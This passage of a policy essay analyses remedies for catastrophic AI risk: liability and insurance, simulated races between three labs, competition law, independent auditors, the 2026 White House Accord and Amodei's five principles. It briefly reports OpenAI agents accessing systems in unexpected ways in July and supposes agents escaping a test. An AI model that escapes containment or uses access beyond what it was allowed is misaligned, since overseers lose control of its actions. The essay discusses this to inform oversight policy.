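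But insurers can't cover the largest disasters. Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, held a little over $700 billion of capital worldwide in 2024 and would be unlikely to risk most of it on one AI model. They also have no past AI catastrophes to base a price on. American nuclear power offers a partial precedent. Operators must buy about $500 million of private cover for each site, and if an accident costs more, all of them contribute to a fund that brings the total to about $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a reason to care about the others' safety. However, the law also caps their liability at roughly that total, so the public bears the risk of any losses beyond it.

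To account for harms that nobody could pay for, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed extra damages in cases of smaller accidents. Suppose that one in every thousand accidents of a certain kind becomes a disaster that does $3.6 trillion of unpayable harm. A court could add about $3.6 billion to the damages for each of the other 999, so companies would pay for the risk of disaster while they still existed. But the court would have to estimate the one-in-a-thousand probability, and the method fails if no smaller accidents precede the disaster.

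Requiring public consent means the company no longer decides alone how much risk to take. Legislators could set the highest risk that a developer may impose on everyone else and demand evidence before training or release. Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites a rough estimate from the AI Futures Project that the chance of catastrophe in the group's scenario would fall from 75% to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. The estimate is the group's judgement and isn't based on data.

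Better information may not restrain a company that knowingly gambles. In the earlier example of a gamble at others' expense, the company broke even at a 4.8% risk and the world as a whole at 2.0%. If the company believed the risk was 10%, it would hold back. If an evaluator then proved that the risk was 3%, the company would go ahead, even though the world could expect to lose. Accurate information restrains such a company only when it reaches someone else with power over the decision, such as a regulator or an insurer, so a confidential report to the company's board isn't enough.

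### Changing what the race rewards

Gan simulates several policies in the previous section's scenario, where three companies race through an 18-month takeoff. The row on sharing the prize is based on Gan's result for a smaller prize.

| Policy | Computing power that racing companies put into capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| Every company raises safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power | 75% | 54% |
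| One company slows to the coordinated pace | 35% (its two rivals) | 57% |
| The three companies share half the prize equally | 8% | 49% |
| A common rule that delays everyone by up to 12 months | 8% | 47% |
| A common rule with no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 6% |
| Every company publishes all its findings at once | 0.06% | 6% |

Extra safety research makes the companies race faster, because the more they know about safety, the less danger another month of delay removes, while being first is worth as much as ever. If they had kept capability research at 50%, the risk by the model's formulas would be about 46% instead of 54%, so the faster race cancels roughly a quarter of the reduction in risk. When Gan makes safety research more productive instead of more plentiful, the faster race cancels 26% to 34% of the reduction. The model may exaggerate this effect, because its companies lose nothing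 by taking computing power away from their customers. Even with the faster race, the extra research lowers the risk by 21 percentage points.

One company's restraint lowers the risk by 18 points, about a quarter of the reduction if every company were held to the same restraint. Most of the 18 points come from the careful company's own systems, which produce a third of the danger in this model. If its rivals ignored its restraint, the risk would still fall to 61%. The rivals' partial slowdown lowers the risk by only about four more points, and it depends on the size of the prize. If the prize were smaller, a slight slowdown by one company would make its rivals speed up.

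Even a moderate rule can help if it applies to all the companies. If all three companies halved their capability research, the takeoff would last about four months longer and the risk would fall from 75% to 66%. This extra time is close to the 126-day delay that Gould and Bostock expect from a 60-day waiting period. By the same rough estimate, a 14-day wait that delayed just one of the three companies by 37 days would lower the risk by less than one percentage point. These figures combine two models and assume a very dangerous takeoff, so they are better for comparing the policies than for predicting their effects.

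Full publication works as well as the common rule because nobody can get ahead when every discovery reaches everyone at once. Each company's research also speeds up all the others, so each has to consider all the danger its research adds. But the model covers only catastrophes caused by losing control of AI. It leaves out terrorists and foreign governments, who could also read the findings, so full publication could reduce the danger of losing control while increasing the danger from them. Gan also points out that a company could publish late or keep some research private, which would bring back part of the race. Publishing only safety findings is much less risky, though in this model it would make the companies race somewhat faster, as other safety gains do.

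Sharing the prize weakens the race without limiting how fast anyone works. If the winner had to give two-thirds of the prize to charity, the effect in the model would be the same as if the three companies shared half of it. The windfall clause, which Bova and colleagues examined in a simpler race, is based on this idea. Companies would have to sign such a pledge before anyone knew who would win, and somebody would have to enforce it against a winner that might be richer than most countries. The pledge also covers only money, so a company or government that wants to win for the sake of power would still race.

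Any limit on speed also needs verification, because a company that secretly advances while the others comply is more likely to win the race. Evaluators inside companies could check how much computing power goes into training and research. As shown earlier, better monitoring doesn't always make an agreement between rivals more stable, so backing the limit with a binding law would be safer than relying on the companies to trust one another.

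### What competition law allows

Competition law makes it risky for companies to agree to slow down. In 1969, the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay smog-reducing equipment, and the companies settled. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe structures, but the court did not accept the dangers of competition as a defense. AI companies that agreed to limit the pace of development would be making a similar argument.

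The companies have more freedom to cooperate on safety standards. According to Gan, the Justice Department's guidance applies a "rule of reason" to qualifying research ventures and standard-setting, which means weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. A shared test for dangerous biological knowledge would probably be easier to defend than an agreement to postpone new models. Splitting the prize among the three companies would be the hardest to defend, because it would look like a cartel dividing its profits.

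The safest course is for Congress to set the pace of AI development by law. Companies are allowed to lobby for a law together, and obeying it isn't a conspiracy. Legislation also partly addresses the suspicion that a slowdown would serve the companies' own interests, because legislators can hear from customers and smaller competitors before they decide.

### Giving later years more weight

Remedies for short-termism try to make decision-makers bear the later consequences of their choices. Since 2015, British regulators have required banks to be able to reclaim bonuses from senior staff for at least seven years after awarding them. A similar rule could require AI companies to be able to reclaim executives' bonuses after serious safety failures. It would do little to prevent catastrophes that happen after that period ends, or ones so severe that nobody would survive to reclaim the money.

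Less frequent financial reporting is a popular idea with mixed evidence. Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2018) found that American firms invested less after they had to report more often in the 1950s and 1960s. But Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal found that after Britain stopped requiring quarterly reports in 2014, most companies continued to publish them and investment hardly changed. A company that depends on impatient investors may keep giving them quarterly figures even when the law doesn't require it.

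As the case of Anthropic showed, public benefit corporations are allowed to be patient but not required to be. A stronger safeguard would give a body with no financial stake the power to veto a release. Governments similarly give central bankers long terms and protect them from dismissal to counter voters' short-termism. The main US centre for testing AI, which is part of the Commerce Department, has much less protection. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff now also report informally to a White House office.

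### Catching mistakes earlier

Outside evaluators can find dangers that a company has missed, but a company that chooses and pays its own evaluator may pick a lenient one. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a remedy in an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. They assigned pollution auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their work. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then cut their pollution. Anthropic has proposed something similar for AI. According to The Decoder, its plan includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to prevent "evaluator shopping", and would require each developer to hire an evaluator that has no financial ties to the developer.

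Anthropic's plan would also make developers report serious security incidents within 15 days. Such reports might have helped in July, since OpenAI staff had already seen warning signs that nobody outside the company could act on. But incident reporting conflicts with liability, because a company that reports a near miss gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it. American aviation has dealt with a similar conflict since the 1970s. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a NASA-run system can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

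Staged release limits how much harm a mistake can do before someone notices it. If a fault too rare for tests to find appears once in every 100,000 uses, a first stage of 500,000 uses would have a 99% chance of revealing it. That stage would produce about five cases, compared with about a thousand in a full launch of 100 million uses. Staged release works for faults that show up early and do limited harm. It would not have stopped OpenAI's agents in July, because the company hadn't released the models they ran on.

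Slower development gives people more time to learn about each system before they build the next. Gan separates the danger of training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, from the danger of using existing models. A pause stops the first danger, but the second remains. In Gan's risk model, if people learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems and raise the total risk. A pause therefore does little good unless researchers use the time to learn how to make systems safer.

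### When the diagnosis is wrong

If a government believed that companies were taking risks out of ignorance when they were actually racing, it might publish detailed comparisons of what each company's unreleased models can do. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, learning how they compared with their rivals never made teams safer and often made them more reckless. The government could instead publish evidence about the dangers without revealing which company was ahead.

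The opposite mistake could also do harm. Suppose that all the companies have overlooked the same danger, and the government, thinking the companies are in a race, encourages them to set standards together. The shared standard would overlook the danger too, while reassuring everyone. Outsiders with different training and tests would be more useful.

A government might also blame a race when the deeper problem is that companies are gambling at the public's expense, and so let the industry choose its own common speed. In Gan's scenario, that would leave a 6% risk, which is probably higher than people outside the industry would choose.

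### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to set up controls that monitor its models and an internal team to check that they work, and to appoint an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The Accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

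According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the companies agreed to form the teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for the controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January, and the companies will "aim" to hold the board committees' first compliance reviews by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

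The Accord deals mainly with failures of foresight. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that one purpose of the controls is to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Unexpected access of this kind happened at OpenAI in July. The common dates also reduce the pressure to race a little, because no signatory falls behind by hiring an auditor when its main American rivals are doing the same.

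But the companies remain free to develop as fast as they like, so in Gan's model they gain as much from speeding up as before. Even if the audits led every company to raise its safety research fivefold, the risk would fall only to the 54% in the table. The Accord also doesn't require companies to publish the audit results, so a knowing gambler could keep an alarming audit private and carry on. The board committees may give slightly more influence to directors who think about later years, depending on who sits on them.

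### The November proposals

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei goes further and asks Congress for binding rules. He sets out five principles, which Stanton (2026) describes in more detail in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

| Principle | Main cause it addresses | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Companies assess the risk whenever they start training a frontier model or deploy one internally, and disclose serious incidents | Failures of foresight | Companies that know the risk and accept it |
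| Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and the government can block dangerous ones | Failures of foresight and deliberate risk-taking | The reward for being first |
| Evaluators work inside companies with roughly the access of an employee | Failures of foresight, and secrecy between rivals | Decisions to ignore what they find |
| A speed limit prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement | Racing | Progress by other routes |
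| The law moderates how fast the whole industry's capabilities advance | Racing | Developers abroad |

None of the five principles is aimed at short-termism, but a binding limit would still restrain an impatient executive. The government's power to block models is the only principle that would directly stop a company that understood the danger and wanted to go ahead. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei already wanted mandatory testing. The essays since then add limits on speed. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down that fit different causes: commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, and work on preventing risks needs time to keep up.

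Anthropic's 14-day waiting period applies the fourth principle to one company. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Anthropic may lengthen the wait. But *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) notes that, only a day before the announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for Gemini's leap. A rival that uses each new model immediately can gain on a company that waits, so the proposed law matters much more than Anthropic's example.

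The law is unlikely to be enacted for now. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to act on AI, but the political scientist Steven Cohen told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation they pass.

Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI also wants to pace development. A binding rule would also remove much of the reason for OpenAI's clause about careless rivals, because if every American developer had to meet the same legal minimum, only foreign or lawbreaking rivals could trigger it. The test of OpenAI's position will be whether it supports the mandatory outside audits that Bores accused it of resisting.

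### Steps with China

The dialogue and incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September mainly address failures of foresight. If a Chinese or American company's agents escaped from a test, an early warning could help companies in the other country avoid the same mistake. It could also stop either government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Neither measure limits how fast anyone develops AI.

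Amodei welcomes the channel and wants to combine cooperation on safety with tighter controls on China's access to AI technology. The controls would cover chips, chipmaking equipment, remote use of data centres and "distillation" (training a model on the outputs of a better one). They are meant to lengthen the American lead so that American companies can slow down without falling behind. But they will not improve safety if the companies use the lead to go faster, and they may make China less willing to trust an agreement.

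### Objections

A common objection to safety rules is that they protect the leading companies. Insurance and audits cost a small company proportionally more than a large one. Applying the rules only to the most capable models would spare most newcomers, though not one that was about to catch up. In Gan's model, however, the race is safer with fewer competitors. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. A government that cared only about the race might therefore welcome a more concentrated industry, even though an industry of two companies would give them enormous power and leave fewer independent people to notice their mistakes.

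Power can also concentrate in the government. Officials who can block a model can favour a friendly company or punish a critical one. Stanton quotes Amodei as wanting a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Published reasons, appeals to a court and a testing centre that didn't report to the White House would all help.

Delay would also cause deaths if advanced AI would save lives. About 62 million people die each year. Even if AI could prevent all these deaths, a one-year delay would save more lives on average than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. Many people doubt that a particular year's delay would lower the risk that much, and the case for delay is weaker if most catastrophes would leave many survivors. But the threshold is low enough that the benefits of AI are a better argument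 against long, unproductive delays than against short ones that researchers use well.

The hardest objection concerns foreign rivals, which Gan's simulations leave out. If China's companies are a few months behind and would take the same risks, a 12-month American delay would lose much of its value once they caught up. A domestic law can safely delay American companies for as long as their lead lasts, but a longer slowdown would need an agreement with China that both sides could verify.

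### Measures that work under several diagnoses

The harder version of the opening example shows why combining policies helps. Waiting would cost that company $50 billion, so learning the true risk wouldn't by itself stop the release. Insurance alone, even if priced at the true 10% risk, would make the company wait only if it covered more than $460 billion of harm, which is over half the capital of all the world's reinsurers.

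Now suppose a law makes the rival finish the same tests, which lowers the cost of waiting to $5 billion. The company would still release early if nothing else changed. But an insurer that knew the true risk would charge $2 billion for only $20 billion of cover, which would raise the cost of releasing early to $6 billion. The company would then wait, although neither measure would have been enough alone.

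Outside evaluation is useful under more of the explanations than any other single measure. Evaluators can find dangers that a company has missed and show its rivals that it is keeping to an agreed pace. They can also tell regulators and insurers when the company is knowingly taking a risk. To do this, they must be independent of the company and able to report to someone who can stop it. The Accord guarantees neither condition, while Amodei's second and third principles together come close to guaranteeing both.

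A waiting period that applies to all developers also works under several of the explanations. It reduces the reward for haste, gives evaluators time to work, and constrains short-sighted managers without having to persuade them. It is weakest against dangers that nobody would find in 60 or 90 days. The value of voluntary restraint by one company depends far more on which explanation is correct, because it can prevent that company's own mistakes but not those of its rivals.
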